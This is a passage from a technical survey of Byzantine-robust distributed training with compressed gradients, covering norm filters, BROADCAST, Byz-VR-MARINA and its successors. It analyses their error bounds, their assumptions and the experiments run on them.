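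Compression works in the opposite direction, because it adds noise to each message separately. From V and the definition of an unbiased compressor, the expected squared distance of a compressed message from the mean gradient μ is at most

ω‖μ‖² + (1+ω)V.

The first term disappears as training approaches a stationary point, but the second remains. For Rand-k, 1+ω equals d/k, and V is roughly ζ²/r when r is much smaller than n. So a worker that sends a tenth of the coordinates must process about ten subsets for its message to be as close to the mean as an uncompressed gradient from one subset.

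Com-LAD's published bound is much looser. It also has an error floor that rises with ω and ζ² and falls with r, but its proof overestimates the compression noise by a factor that grows with n/r. As a result, part of the floor remains even if every worker processes all the data, although V is then zero and the honest messages differ only by noise that shrinks with the gradient.

The theorem also requires ω to be below roughly r/(4κn), a condition the method's own experiment does not meet. The experiment used 100 workers, 30 of them Byzantine, with r = 3. Even with the best possible κ, 0.75, ω would have to be below about 0.006, which would require the workers to send all 100 coordinates. They sent 30, which gives ω = 2.3.

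The experiments therefore have to be judged on their own, and they are small. Li, Allouah and colleagues trained a linear regression with 100 parameters and one data point in each subset. The attackers multiplied their messages by −2. With compression, r = 3 gave a lower loss than r = 1 for the trimmed mean, with or without first averaging each vector with its neighbours. The version with neighbour averaging did best overall, while the plain trimmed mean with r = 3 was slightly worse than a method that discards messages based on their length. Without compression and with 20 attackers, r = 20 came very close to the exact protection of *DRACO*, which needs r = 41.

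The comparison omits momentum. The server reassigns the subsets at random every round, so the disagreement between workers changes from round to round, and momentum could reduce it by averaging over rounds. At β = 0.9, momentum would cut the variance of this disagreement by a factor of 19, about as much as r = 16 does with 100 workers, without computing any extra gradients. Li, Allouah and colleagues exclude rival methods that rely on workers' past messages because a worker that is honest now may have been Byzantine before. That reason does not apply when the same machines stay Byzantine throughout.

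### When repeated computation is worth it

Repetition leaves the size of uploads unchanged but multiplies the time spent computing gradients, which compression cannot reduce. In Bernstein and colleagues' ResNet-50 test, computing gradients took about two thirds of ordinary training time, and sign voting reduced the total by a quarter. With r = 2 and minibatches of the same size, computation alone would take a third longer than ordinary training, and the total would be about 40% longer. Redundancy makes more sense where the network is very slow compared with the processors, or where workers can use smaller minibatches, as in Sohn and colleagues' less compute-intensive runs.

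Workers must also be allowed to see one another's data. This is usually possible in a data centre, although Com-LAD requires every machine to have access to the whole dataset. Federated learning normally rules it out, because the data are private and an attacker that controls one device would also receive other users' data. Yet data disagreement is hardest to avoid in federated learning. An operator that is free to distribute the data can shuffle them before training, so that all workers have nearly the same mixture, which removes most of ζ² at r = 1.

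## 2019–2021: the first combinations of compression and robust aggregation

From 2019, researchers also tried separating compression from defence, instead of using one vote for both. Workers compress their gradients with any standard compressor, and the server uses a filter or a robust aggregation rule as the defence. Early results showed that the two interfere with each other.

### Discarding the longest messages

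Ghosh, Maity and colleagues (2019), in *Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback*, proposed one of the first methods of this kind, which appeared in a journal in 2021. It works with any contractive compressor, such as Top-k or scaled signs. Each round has three steps:

1. Every worker computes the gradient on all its data, compresses it and sends it.
2. The server computes the length of each message and discards the longest ones. It discards a fraction β of all messages, which must be at least the fraction φ of attackers.
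3. The server averages the remaining messages and updates the model.

An attacker needs a very long vector to move the average far, and the filter removes such vectors. A vector of ordinary length passes the filter but moves the average only a little. The filter also takes little compute, since the server sorts one number per worker instead of computing a median in every coordinate.

The server has to measure the lengths itself, because an attacker reporting its own could send a long vector and claim that it was short. Ghosh and colleagues also analyse a version in which workers report the length of their uncompressed gradients, but it assumes that attackers apply the compressor correctly to whatever vector they have chosen. That assumption fits systems in which a separate component, such as a network switch, compresses gradients for a group of machines.

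### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes that all workers' examples come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the gradient's coordinates are sub-exponential, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than in an exponential distribution. Gupta and colleagues list this among the restrictive assumptions of early work on the problem.

If each worker holds N examples, the squared gradient falls as 1/T, down to an error floor of the order of

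d²·[φ²/N + (1−ρ)/N + 1/(nN)],

leaving out logarithmic factors. The gradient here is that of the expected loss on new data, so the last term would remain even with honest workers and no compression. The first term comes from the attackers and the second from compression.

Without compression, ρ is 1 and the second term disappears. The floor then depends on φ, n and N as it does with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, and for strongly convex losses no method can improve on that dependence. To keep this result with compression, Ghosh and colleagues need ρ to be at least 1−φ², which is 0.99 with 10% attackers. Scaled signs reach a ρ of only about 0.64 when the gradient's coordinates follow a bell curve, which makes the compression term about 36 times the attackers' term, ignoring constants.

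The factor d² also makes the floor uninformative for neural networks. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, the network had about 800,000 parameters and each worker held 300 images, so d²/N was about 2 billion. They acknowledge that their dependence on d may not be optimal.

The theorem holds only if the compressor is accurate enough for the number of attackers. The condition is roughly ρ > 4φ + 2β if attackers must use the compressor, and ρ > 4φ + 4β if they may send anything. The table gives the smallest ρ that the full conditions allow when the server discards as many messages as there are attackers. The last column is for a version with error feedback.

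| Attackers | Attackers must use the compressor | Attackers may send anything | Anything, with error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.36 | any |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.65 | any |
| 15% | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.83 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Top-k guarantees only ρ = k/d. If 10% of workers are unrestricted attackers and there is no error feedback, the honest workers would therefore have to send about two thirds of their coordinates to be sure of meeting the condition. Fewer would be enough if most of each gradient's length were in a few coordinates.

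### Adding error feedback

Workers can also use error feedback, while the server filters and averages as before. The guarantee then holds for any contractive compressor, however coarse, when up to 10% of workers are attackers (see table).

In exchange, the error floor gains a term proportional to φ²G²(1−ρ)/ρ, where G² is an upper bound on the squared length of the honest workers' gradients during training. This term is zero without attackers, but unlike the other terms it does not shrink as workers get more data. With 10% attackers and ρ = 0.1, it is more than 11G², which makes the bound uninformative because the squared length of the gradient could hardly exceed G² anyway.

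The term comes from the remainders that workers carry forward. At ρ = 0.1, the proof has to allow for a remainder about five times as long as the largest uncompressed step. Messages from honest workers can therefore be much longer than the current gradient, so the filter has to accept equally long messages from attackers.

### How the filter performed

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method with 200 workers, mostly using scaled signs. The first task was a linear regression with 1,000 parameters and 4,000 examples. In this task, 10 or 20 workers added Gaussian noise to their gradients, and the server discarded 12 or 22 messages, respectively. Training converged better with this filter than with plain averaging of the compressed messages or majority voting on signs. Error feedback made convergence faster. In a separate comparison using QSGD, training without compression needed at least 15 times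 as many bits to reach the same accuracy.

They also trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. When attackers added Gaussian noise, the filter did as well as a trimmed mean of uncompressed gradients. When attackers used random labels or label flipping, training went nearly as well as it did without attackers. Training still converged with 40% of workers flipping labels, a far larger share than the theorem covers, but failed at 50%.

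The server needs a good estimate of the number of attackers. With 40 attackers among the 200 workers, discarding only 30 messages clearly harmed training.

Added Gaussian noise is an easy test, because it makes messages longer and the filter looks for exactly that.

### Attackers of ordinary length

Gorbunov and colleagues object that Byzantine workers can get past a norm-based filter by hiding in the noise, as they do in the "a little is enough" attack. The filter can fail even without noise. If all the honest workers send the same gradient g and the attackers send −0.99g, the attackers' vectors have slightly smaller norms, so the server discards only honest ones.

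With two attackers among ten workers, six honest messages remain and the average is (6 − 1.98)/8 = 0.5 times g. Training slows but still moves in the right direction. With four attackers, only two honest messages remain, and the average is −0.33 times g. The attackers are a minority of the workers but send most of the messages that remain after the server's filtering, so the loss rises. In general, this attack reverses the step once more than about a third of the workers are hostile.

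The filter has no finite κ, because any rule with a finite κ would have to return g exactly in this example. Allouah and colleagues note that a related rule, comparative gradient elimination, cannot guarantee convergence even when all workers have the same data distribution.

This does not contradict the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues, which assumes that there are fewer attackers, that workers use all their data in every round, and that the data come from one distribution. Under the last two conditions, all the honest gradients become short, apart from sampling error, as training approaches a stationary point, so attackers must also send short vectors to pass the filter. With small minibatches, honest messages stay long because of their noise even when the true gradient is nearly zero, so an attacker can send a vector many times longer than the true gradient without standing out. Differences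 between the workers' data have the same effect.

Ghosh and colleagues tested an attack much like the one in the example, in which each attacker sent its own gradient multiplied by −0.9. Training converged with up to 40% attackers in the regression and 33% on MNIST. The success at 40% is probably due to noise that helped the server. Each worker in the regression had only 20 examples, so gradient lengths varied by roughly 16% between workers, and an attacker's message was not certain to pass the filter just because it had been shortened by 10%. Attackers that knew the lengths of the honest gradients could have chosen lengths that were sure to pass.

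### Why averaging removes compression noise and a robust rule may not

A server can replace the filter with a robust aggregation rule, but compression noise weakens that defence too. In the simplest case, with no minibatch noise and no differences in data between workers, all honest workers have the same gradient g. If each applies Rand-k independently, each message they send has an expected squared error of (d/k − 1)‖g‖².

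If all n workers are honest and the server averages their messages, the independent errors partly cancel, and the expected squared error falls to (d/k − 1)‖g‖²/n. The remaining error has mean zero, so it tends to cancel over many rounds.

A robust rule comes with a weaker promise. The variance of the honest messages is about (d/k − 1)‖g‖², so a rule with coefficient κ may have a squared error of about

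κ(d/k − 1)‖g‖².

This expression does not shrink as more workers join if the share of attackers stays the same. The attackers may also be able to push the error in the same harmful direction every round, so that it would not cancel over time.

The table compares the two errors, as multiples of ‖g‖², when workers send a tenth of their coordinates (d/k = 10) and the rule has the best possible κ, f/(n−2f).

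| Workers | Attackers | Error of the average if all workers were honest | Error allowed to the best robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.45 | 3 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.045 | 3 |

If the squared error is below ‖g‖², the combined vector must point broadly in the direction of g. With one attacker among 20 workers, the worst result within the allowed error is about 0.29g, a short step in the right direction. With four attackers, the allowed error is large enough to permit a result of −0.73g, so the bound no longer guarantees progress. Without compression, any robust rule would return g exactly in both cases.

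Setting the allowed error equal to ‖g‖² gives the largest share of attackers for which the best possible rule still guarantees progress. The condition is φ < 1/(1 + d/k):

| Share of coordinates sent | Attackers for which progress is guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 100% | below 50% |
| 50% | below 33% |
| 10% | below 9% |
| 1% | below 1% |

Common aggregation rules have a larger κ than the best possible rule, so their error bounds are larger. With 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and d/k = 10, the bounds that Allouah and colleagues proved allow a squared error of about 3‖g‖² for the trimmed mean and 40‖g‖² for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians. The best possible rule would allow 0.5‖g‖².

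These figures are upper bounds on the error, and an attacker may be unable to cause an error that large. The calculation leaves out the error of the honest mean, which is small when there are many workers.

Some rules, however, fail badly on sparse messages even without an attacker. Suppose 20 honest workers all have a gradient of 1 in one coordinate. Under Rand-k with d/k = 10, each worker sends 10 in that coordinate with probability 0.1, and otherwise the server fills in a 0. A trimmed mean set up for four attackers drops the four largest values, so it returns 0 unless at least five workers have sent the coordinate, which happens only about 4% of the time. On average the rule returns 0.05 instead of 1, so training would run at a twentieth of its normal speed. The coordinate-wise median is worse, because it returns 0 unless at least half the workers send the coordinate.

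The same problem may explain another result from Ghosh and colleagues. When 10% of the workers in the regression were attackers and workers sent only the largest 100 of 1,000 coordinates, the filter on lengths converged better than the trimmed mean. The filter keeps or discards whole messages, so it does not treat the rare non-zero values in a coordinate as outliers.

Later methods avoid the amplification by making honest messages more alike, either by compressing changes in the gradient or by having all workers send the same random coordinates.

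### A proof for the geometric median

*BROADCAST* (Zhu and Ling, 2021) analysed the direct combination of unbiased compression and a robust rule, the geometric median. It compared this combination with compressed training by plain averaging when there are no attackers.

Their theorems cover strongly convex losses with curvature between μ and L. Each worker computes its gradient on one randomly chosen example, with noise of variance at most σ², and data disagreement is at most ζ². The theorems bound the expected squared distance between the model and the best model.

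Without attackers, this distance shrinks exponentially until it reaches a floor of

(σ² + ζ²)/(μL).

The compressor's constant ω appears only in the limit on the learning rate, which must be at most 2/((μ+L)(1+ω)), and not in the floor. For Rand-k with a tenth of the coordinates, ω is 9, so this limit is ten times smaller than without compression. Unbiased compression thus slows training but does not worsen the final result. If the learning rate shrinks over time, the floor disappears.

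With attackers and an exactly computed geometric median, the floor is at most

(2/μ²)·(2C²σ² + 2C²ζ² + 2C²ωG²), with C = (2−2φ)/(1−2φ).

G² is now an upper bound on the expected squared length of an honest worker's gradient on one example. Compression adds the term 2C²ωG². The learning rate does not appear in the resulting bound, so smaller steps do not lower it.

The constant C comes from a short argument. Suppose the server receives the vectors zᵢ and their geometric median is y.

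1. By definition, the total distance from y to all the vectors is no larger than the total distance from zero to all the vectors.
2. For each attacker, moving from zero to y can reduce the distance by at most ‖y‖. The attackers therefore account for a reduction of at most f‖y‖, however far away their vectors are.
3. For each honest worker, the distance to y is at least ‖y‖ − ‖zᵢ‖.
4. Combining these facts gives (n−2f)‖y‖ ≤ 2Σ‖zᵢ‖, where the sum runs over the honest workers only. Hence ‖y‖ is at most C times the average length of the honest vectors.

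Zhu and Ling measure the error of the geometric median by subtracting the true gradient from every vector and applying this result. Each honest vector then consists of compression error, minibatch noise and data disagreement. The first two are zero on average, so the expected squares of all three add up to at most ωG² + σ² + ζ². The extra factor of 2 in the theorem allows for a server that computes the geometric median only approximately.

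C² is also the κ that Allouah and colleagues later proved for the geometric median, so Zhu and Ling's compression term is the amplification described above, with a κ that is always at least 4.

The two floors differ because errors build up differently over many rounds. When the server averages unbiased messages, the error has mean zero, so it adds to the squared distance from the optimum only in proportion to γ², where γ is the learning rate. The pull toward the optimum reduces that distance in proportion to γ, so the part of the floor that comes from noise is proportional to γ and shrinks with smaller steps. The output of the geometric median can be biased, and a constant bias pushes the model in the same direction every round by an amount proportional to γ. The pull toward the optimum is also proportional to γ, so the learning rate cancels and smaller steps don't reduce the part of the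 floor that comes from bias.

### How large the bound is

Zhu and Ling's main experiments used 50 honest workers and 20 Byzantine ones. The honest workers used Rand-k to send 10% of their coordinates. This gives φ = 2/7, C = 10/3 and ω = 9, so the compression term 2C²ωG² is 200G². Even the best possible rule, with κ = 2/3, would be allowed a compression error of up to 6G² here.

The factor 2/μ² turns 200G² into 400G²/μ² in the bound on the squared distance. But the theorem's assumptions imply that the squared distance cannot exceed G²/μ², because the gradient norm of a strongly convex loss is at least μ times the distance to the optimum. The bound is therefore 400 times the largest possible squared distance, so it gives no information about where training ends up. Setting φ = 0 does not fix this, because C is then 2 and the compression term is still 72G².

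Gorbunov and colleagues point out the more basic problem that the gradient of a strongly convex loss grows without limit far from the optimum, so no finite G² can bound it everywhere. The assumption could still hold if the model stayed within a bounded region, but the theorem does not include that restriction. Gorbunov and colleagues also note that the floor stays above zero even when all honest workers have the same data.

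Comparing two upper bounds cannot prove that one method is worse than another, because the larger bound may be looser. The proof shows how compression noise could become a lasting error, and the experiments provide the evidence that it does.

### Experiments with compressed messages and the geometric median

Zhu and Ling first trained logistic regression, a linear classifier with a strongly convex loss, on two standard datasets. COVTYPE has 581,012 examples with 54 features, and Mushrooms has 8,124 examples with 112 features. They divided the examples evenly and at random among the 50 honest workers. The 20 Byzantine workers used three attacks:

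- In the Gaussian attack, they sent the honest mean plus noise of variance 30 in each coordinate.
- In the sign-flipping attack, they sent −3 times the honest mean.
- In the zero-gradient attack, they sent −2.5 times the honest mean, so that all the uncompressed vectors would add up to zero.

The attackers also had to compress their messages, but they used Top-k instead of Rand-k to keep the attacks strong.

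Plain averaging failed under all three attacks. The geometric median worked much better without compression, especially when workers used SAGA, a method that reduces minibatch noise. A worker using SAGA stores the latest gradient for each of its examples. When it draws an example again, it sends the change in that example's gradient plus the average of all the stored gradients. The noise fades as the model converges because the stored gradients become accurate.

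Adding Rand-k made the geometric median less accurate under the Gaussian attack and left large errors under the other two attacks. This happened with and without SAGA, as the theory suggests, because SAGA removes the σ² term from the bound but not the compression term. BROADCAST, which uses SAGA and compresses changes in the gradient, withstood all three attacks slightly better than uncompressed training did, which Zhu and Ling attribute to Top-k limiting the attackers. Compressing changes without SAGA gave worse results, so both stochastic gradient noise and compression noise mattered.

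They then compared BROADCAST with the two earlier defences on COVTYPE. SignSGD failed under almost every attack and did not converge even when there was no attack. Zhu and Ling attribute this to accumulated compression noise. Differences between the workers' data are an unlikely cause, because they had shuffled the examples. A more specific explanation is that the noise in gradients from single examples can be very skewed, as in the earlier example with 50 and −1.

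The message-length filter, set to discard 30% of messages, stopped the Gaussian attack but not the other two. Compression noise probably helped the attackers. Rand-k with d/k = 10 multiplies the typical length of an honest message by √10 (about 3.2), while a sign-flipping attacker's message was at most 3 times as long as the honest mean. Gradients from single examples also tend to be longer than their mean. Many honest messages were therefore longer than the attackers' messages, so the filter discarded them first. If all 21 discarded messages were honest, the remaining 29 honest workers could not outweigh 20 attackers whose vectors were three times as long and pointed the opposite way.

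BROADCAST was also tested with Krum and with the coordinate-wise median in place of the geometric median. The geometric median did best without attackers. Under attack, the ranking depended on the dataset. On COVTYPE, the geometric median was best against Gaussian messages and about equal to Krum against sign flipping and zero-gradient attacks. On Mushrooms, the coordinate-wise median was slightly better against the latter two attacks.

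The last experiment used 180 honest workers and 20 Byzantine ones to train a small neural network on MNIST. The workers used minibatches of five images and again sent 10% of their coordinates. SignSGD was unstable, but BROADCAST reached high accuracy under all three attacks, although its theory does not cover neural networks.

Sign flipping was too weak in this setting to stop even plain averaging. The attackers' vectors cancelled only 60 of the 180 honest gradients, so the average still pointed in the right direction. But the filter, now discarding 15% of the messages, ended about 8 percentage points below BROADCAST. Zhu and Ling attribute this to its failure to remove all the malicious messages. If it removed honest messages instead, the attackers' share of the average would have been larger than with no filter.

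These runs all used shuffled data and only three fairly crude attacks. They show that direct compression can cause a defence that works on full gradients to fail, but they don't show how BROADCAST performs with very unequal data or against the "a little is enough" attack.

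## 2021–2024: compressing changes in the gradient instead of the gradient

Compression adds noise proportional to the squared length of the vector a worker compresses. A worker's gradient can stay long throughout training, especially if its data differ from the other workers' data, but the change in its gradient from one round to the next usually shrinks as training settles. If workers compress these changes and the server adds them to its previous estimate, the noise shrinks too, and malicious updates become harder to disguise as noise.

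### A two-round example

Suppose the server has stored a worker's gradient, (7, −5, 4, −3, 1), and the gradient then changes slightly over two rounds. The worker uses Rand-2, which has ω = 1.5, so the expected squared error is 1.5 times the squared length of whatever vector it compresses.

| Round | Gradient | Error if the worker compresses the gradient | Change | Error if the worker compresses the change |
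|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, −5, 4, −2, 1) | 123 | (−1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (5.5, −5, 4, −1.5, 1) | 112 | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.75 |

With 4 attackers among 20 workers, the best possible κ is 1/3. This gradient has a squared length of 82. If all the honest workers had it, the best robust rule could have a squared error of about 41 in the first round when workers compress gradients, but only about 1 when they compress changes.

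However, the errors in the last column add up. After the second round, the server's version of the gradient has an expected squared error of 3.75, and later rounds would not reduce it. Workers can either send an uncompressed gradient occasionally, or compress the difference between their current gradient and the server's version, so that each message also corrects earlier errors.

Minibatches cause another problem, because switching examples can change a worker's gradient far more than the training step does. Suppose one example's gradient goes from 50 to 49.8 in a training step, and another's goes from −1 to −1.1. A worker that uses the first example before the step and the second after it computes a change of −51.1, although neither gradient has moved by more than 0.2. Compressing changes therefore helps only if the worker also controls its minibatch noise.

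### BROADCAST and its reference vectors

In BROADCAST, each worker i has a reference vector hᵢ, and the server keeps an identical copy. The reference vectors come from DIANA, a method for training without attackers. A round has four steps:

1. Worker i computes gᵢ, its gradient after SAGA has reduced the minibatch noise.
2. It compresses gᵢ − hᵢ and sends the result, mᵢ.
3. The server reconstructs each gradient as hᵢ + mᵢ and takes the geometric median of the n reconstructions.
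4. Both sides update the reference: hᵢ ← hᵢ + βmᵢ.

Here β is a damping factor, unrelated to momentum. Without damping (β = 1), Rand-2 would multiply the expected squared gap between the reference and a fixed gradient by 1.5 every round. With β = 1/(1+ω) = 0.4, that expected squared gap falls by 40% per round. For Rand-k, this choice of β exactly cancels the scaling by d/k, so the reference copies the true values of k random coordinates. In a test with β set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, BROADCAST ended at almost the same point for all three values.

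The theorem for BROADCAST covers strongly convex losses with curvature between μ and L. If the server computes the geometric median exactly, the squared distance from the best model shrinks exponentially to a floor of about

8.2(1+6ω)C²ζ²/μ², with C = (2−2φ)/(1−2φ).

The floor for direct compression also contained the minibatch noise and the bound G² on the length of the gradients, but BROADCAST's floor contains neither. Zhu and Ling conclude that BROADCAST achieves compression "for free".

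The price is hidden in a condition of the theorem, which requires

ωC² ≤ μ²/(56L²).

C is at least 2 and μ is at most L, so ω cannot exceed 1/224, and Rand-k would have to send at least 99.6% of the coordinates. In most problems the limit is far lower. For μ/L = 0.001, which Gorbunov and colleagues describe as well conditioned, the limit on ω is about 4.5 billionths, even with no attackers. In a model with a million parameters, leaving out a single coordinate would make ω more than 200 times that limit.

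BROADCAST's own experiments also do not meet the condition, so the theorem does not apply to them. With 20 attackers among 70 workers and a tenth of the coordinates sent, ωC² is 100, at least 5,600 times the limit. BROADCAST still withstood the attacks, which suggests that the condition is much stricter than necessary.

When the share of attackers falls to zero, C² falls only to 4, so the floor stays well above zero if the workers' data differ. The guaranteed convergence is also slow, because the permitted learning rate shrinks with the square of the number of examples per worker. Each worker had about 11,600 examples in the larger of the two logistic regression experiments. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that even without attackers or compression, this guarantee is much worse than the known one for SAGA. They attribute this to combining SAGA with robust aggregation. The analysis of SAGA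 depends heavily on the combined gradient being right on average, but the geometric median, like all known robust rules, is biased.

Memory is also a practical limit. For a model with a billion parameters, SAGA's stored gradients would take up 4 terabytes on a worker with 1,000 examples, and the server would need another 400 gigabytes for the references for 100 workers.

### Byz-VR-MARINA: changes plus occasional full gradients

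Gorbunov and colleagues built their method, Byz-VR-MARINA, on a different way of reducing minibatch noise, one that tolerates bias. The server keeps only one vector between rounds, its latest combined gradient R. In each round:

1. The server broadcasts R and the result of a random draw, and every worker takes the step θ ← θ − γR.
2. With a small probability r (no longer the redundancy), every worker computes the gradient on all its data and sends it uncompressed.
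3. Otherwise, each worker draws a minibatch, computes its gradient at both the new and the old parameters, and sends the compressed difference. The server adds R to each difference it receives.
4. The server applies a robust rule to the n resulting vectors, and the output becomes the new R.

Using the same minibatch at both points solves the problem with the gradients of 50 and −1, because the worker then sends a change of −0.2 or −0.1, depending on the example, and never −51.1.

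The proof starts from a standard inequality. Let F be the honest workers' average loss, θ and θ′ the parameters before and after a step, and L a constant such that the gradient of F changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then

F(θ′) ≤ F(θ) − (γ/2)‖∇F(θ)‖² − (1/(2γ) − L/2)‖θ′−θ‖² + (γ/2)‖R−∇F(θ)‖².

The last term is the harm done by an inaccurate R. Compressing changes increases this term in proportion to the squared length of a step, because the gradient changes little when the model moves little. The third term is negative and also proportional to the squared step length, and its coefficient grows in magnitude as the learning rate γ shrinks. A small enough learning rate therefore cancels the compression noise, however coarse the compressor is. BROADCAST's condition on ω does not contain the learning rate, so smaller steps cannot help satisfy it.

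Gorbunov and colleagues describe a robust rule by a constant c. Its squared error is at most cφ times the average squared distance between two honest vectors. That distance is about twice the variance, so a rule with coefficient κ satisfies this definition with cφ = κ/2. In terms of κ, their theorem bounds the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen round by

2(F₀−F*)/(γT) + 12κζ²/r.

The first term falls as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for ordinary minibatch training. When all honest workers have the same data, the second term is zero and training can reach any accuracy. The theorem was the first to cover non-convex losses and arbitrary attackers for a method with compression. It doesn't require bounded gradients or a nearly exact compressor. If the loss also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient norm is at least 2μ times the excess loss, training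 converges exponentially to the floor. Strongly convex losses and some non-convex ones satisfy this condition.

### Where the factor 1/r comes from

Full-gradient rounds use more bandwidth and computation than other rounds, so their probability r has to be small. Gorbunov and colleagues set r to the smaller of 1/(1+ω) and the share of a worker's data in one minibatch. On average, full gradients then add no more bandwidth or computation per round than an ordinary round uses. If workers normally send a tenth of their coordinates and r is 0.1, they upload 19% of a full gradient per round on average. If a minibatch contains only 1% of the data, r falls to 0.01.

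The error floor of Byz-VR-MARINA, 12κζ²/r, is therefore 10 or 100 times larger than it would be at r = 1. The lower bound for any algorithm is of order φζ², and this floor exceeds that order by a factor of 1/r, which grows with compression.

The factor seems to come from the proof, not the method. A full-gradient round replaces R completely, which removes any earlier error and leaves a squared error of at most κζ². In the other rounds, the honest vectors differ only in their compressed changes, and a low learning rate keeps those changes small. The published proof bounds the two kinds of round together. If it bounded them separately, the data disagreement would enter only once per full-gradient round, and the floor would be about 2κζ², with a similar limit on the learning rate.

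Data disagreement can also grow with the gradient. A common way to allow for this is to replace ζ² with ζ² + B‖∇F‖² for a constant B. This matters for very large models that can fit every example, where ζ² may be zero while B is not. With this change, the published theorem also limits the number of attackers. For B = 1, r = 0.1 and the best possible κ, it applies only if the fraction of attackers is at most about 0.4%.

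### The five-worker experiment

The main test of Byz-VR-MARINA matched the case in which its floor is zero. Four honest workers and one attacker trained a logistic regression on a9a, a standard binary classification dataset, and every worker had the whole dataset. The server used the coordinate-wise median with bucketing. It put the five messages into random groups of at most two, averaged each group and took the median of the three averages, only one of which the attacker could corrupt.

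Gorbunov and colleagues compared Byz-VR-MARINA with other methods under four attacks (sign flipping, label flipping, inner product manipulation and "a little is enough") and without an attacker. Only Byz-VR-MARINA converged exponentially. The uncompressed baselines were ordinary training and training with momentum. The compressed baselines used Rand-k to keep a tenth of the coordinates, with and without DIANA's reference vectors. DIANA removes compression noise but not minibatch noise, so the result fits the argument that a method has to reduce both. In a further test under "a little is enough", Byz-VR-MARINA needed fewer transmitted bits with compression than without it.

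The results were more mixed when the workers held separate parts of the data and there were five attackers. Without compression, momentum was the best defence against sign and label flipping, while Byz-VR-MARINA did better when there was no attack and against the two subtler attacks. With compression, Byz-VR-MARINA beat both compressed baselines except under sign flipping, where it was slower but still improving after ordinary compressed training had stalled. The data were shuffled before the split, so the disagreement between workers was probably small, and these runs provide little evidence about the factor 1/r.

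### When only some workers take part

All these methods assume that every worker takes part in every round. In federated learning, a server with millions of devices normally contacts only a few at a time, so Byzantine workers can be the majority in a round by chance. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server picks 5 at random, they will be the majority in about 5% of rounds. A robust rule gives no protection in those rounds, and one can be enough to ruin the model.

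Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, solved this by limiting the length of each compressed change to a multiple of ‖θ′−θ‖, the distance the model has just moved. Smoothness already restricts honest changes in this way, so a suitable limit hardly affects them. A Byzantine majority can then shift R only by an amount proportional to the last step, which becomes small as training converges.

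Malinovsky and colleagues' extension of Byz-VR-MARINA converges even if the server contacts only one worker in an ordinary round and that worker is Byzantine. The limit does not apply to full gradients, so the server can contact a larger group in full-gradient rounds. They also propose a heuristic that uses the same kind of limit to adapt any Byzantine-robust method to partial participation, and illustrate it in experiments.

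### A running estimate for each worker

In Byz-VR-MARINA, the honest workers' changes are added to R, which already contains the attackers' influence from earlier rounds. Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, changed one line of the algorithm to prevent this. In their version, Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0, the server keeps a separate running estimate gᵢ for each worker and adds the worker's compressed change to that estimate:

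gᵢ ← gᵢ + Q(change in worker i's minibatch gradient).

Here Q is the compressor. Honest workers' estimates now contain only information from honest workers and are correct on average. The server still applies a robust rule to all n estimates in every round, but the rule's error no longer carries over into the next round's estimates.

The floor falls to

4κζ² + 2ζ²√(κ/(n−f)),

which does not depend on r or ω. With many workers, it is almost the same as the floor of 4κζ² for uncompressed training with full gradients. The number of rounds also falls. The part of the bound that comes from attackers shrinks by a factor of √ω, or by the square root of the number of minibatches in a worker's dataset if that is larger. In exchange, the server has to store n vectors between rounds instead of one.

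An attacker controls its own stored estimate and can make it very large over several rounds. This does no extra harm, because a robust rule must handle arbitrary vectors anyway. But in Dong's penalty method, the server adds the stored vectors together, so it has to shorten them.

### Byz-DASHA-PAGE: no uncompressed rounds

Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 still needs rounds in which everyone uploads a full gradient. Byz-DASHA-PAGE, also by Rammal and colleagues, removes them by treating the two sources of noise separately. Each worker keeps two vectors. One, hᵢ, is its own estimate of its full gradient, and the other, gᵢ, is the server's compressed version of that estimate. In each round, worker i

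1. updates hᵢ to hᵢ′, either by computing the full gradient, with probability r, or by adding the change in a minibatch gradient,
2. sends mᵢ = Q(hᵢ′ − hᵢ − a(gᵢ − hᵢ)),
3. updates gᵢ ← gᵢ + mᵢ, as the server also does.

The message contains the latest change plus a correction for a fraction a, typically 1/(2ω+1), of the gap left by earlier compression. If hᵢ stops changing, the corrections gradually close the gap. The occasional full gradient now only removes minibatch noise, so the worker needs to upload a full gradient uncompressed only once, at the start.

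Byz-DASHA-PAGE has the same floor as Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0. Its bound on the number of rounds is better because the noise from minibatch sampling and the noise from compression no longer multiply each other. Suppose a worker has 10,000 examples, uses minibatches of 100 and sends a tenth of its coordinates, so that ω is 9. The combined noise factor is then about 32 for Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 and 10 for Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

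These figures leave out constants, which can reverse the ranking. For a small test problem, Rammal and colleagues calculated that their theorems allow learning rates of up to 0.0004 for the original Byz-VR-MARINA, 0.02 for version 2.0 and 0.012 for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. The large gain over the original came from the separate estimates.

With B = 1 and the best possible κ, the theorem for both new methods covers an attacker share of up to about 12%, compared with 0.4% for the original method at r = 0.1.

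### Byz-EF21: biased compressors

Top-k often works better in practice than Rand-k, but its errors do not average out, so none of the theorems above cover it. Byz-EF21, a further method by Rammal and colleagues, allows any contractive compressor. Each worker computes the gradient on all its data in every round, and the update is simple:

gᵢ ← gᵢ + C(∇Fᵢ − gᵢ),

where C is the compressor, ∇Fᵢ is worker i's current full gradient and gᵢ is again the server's version of it.

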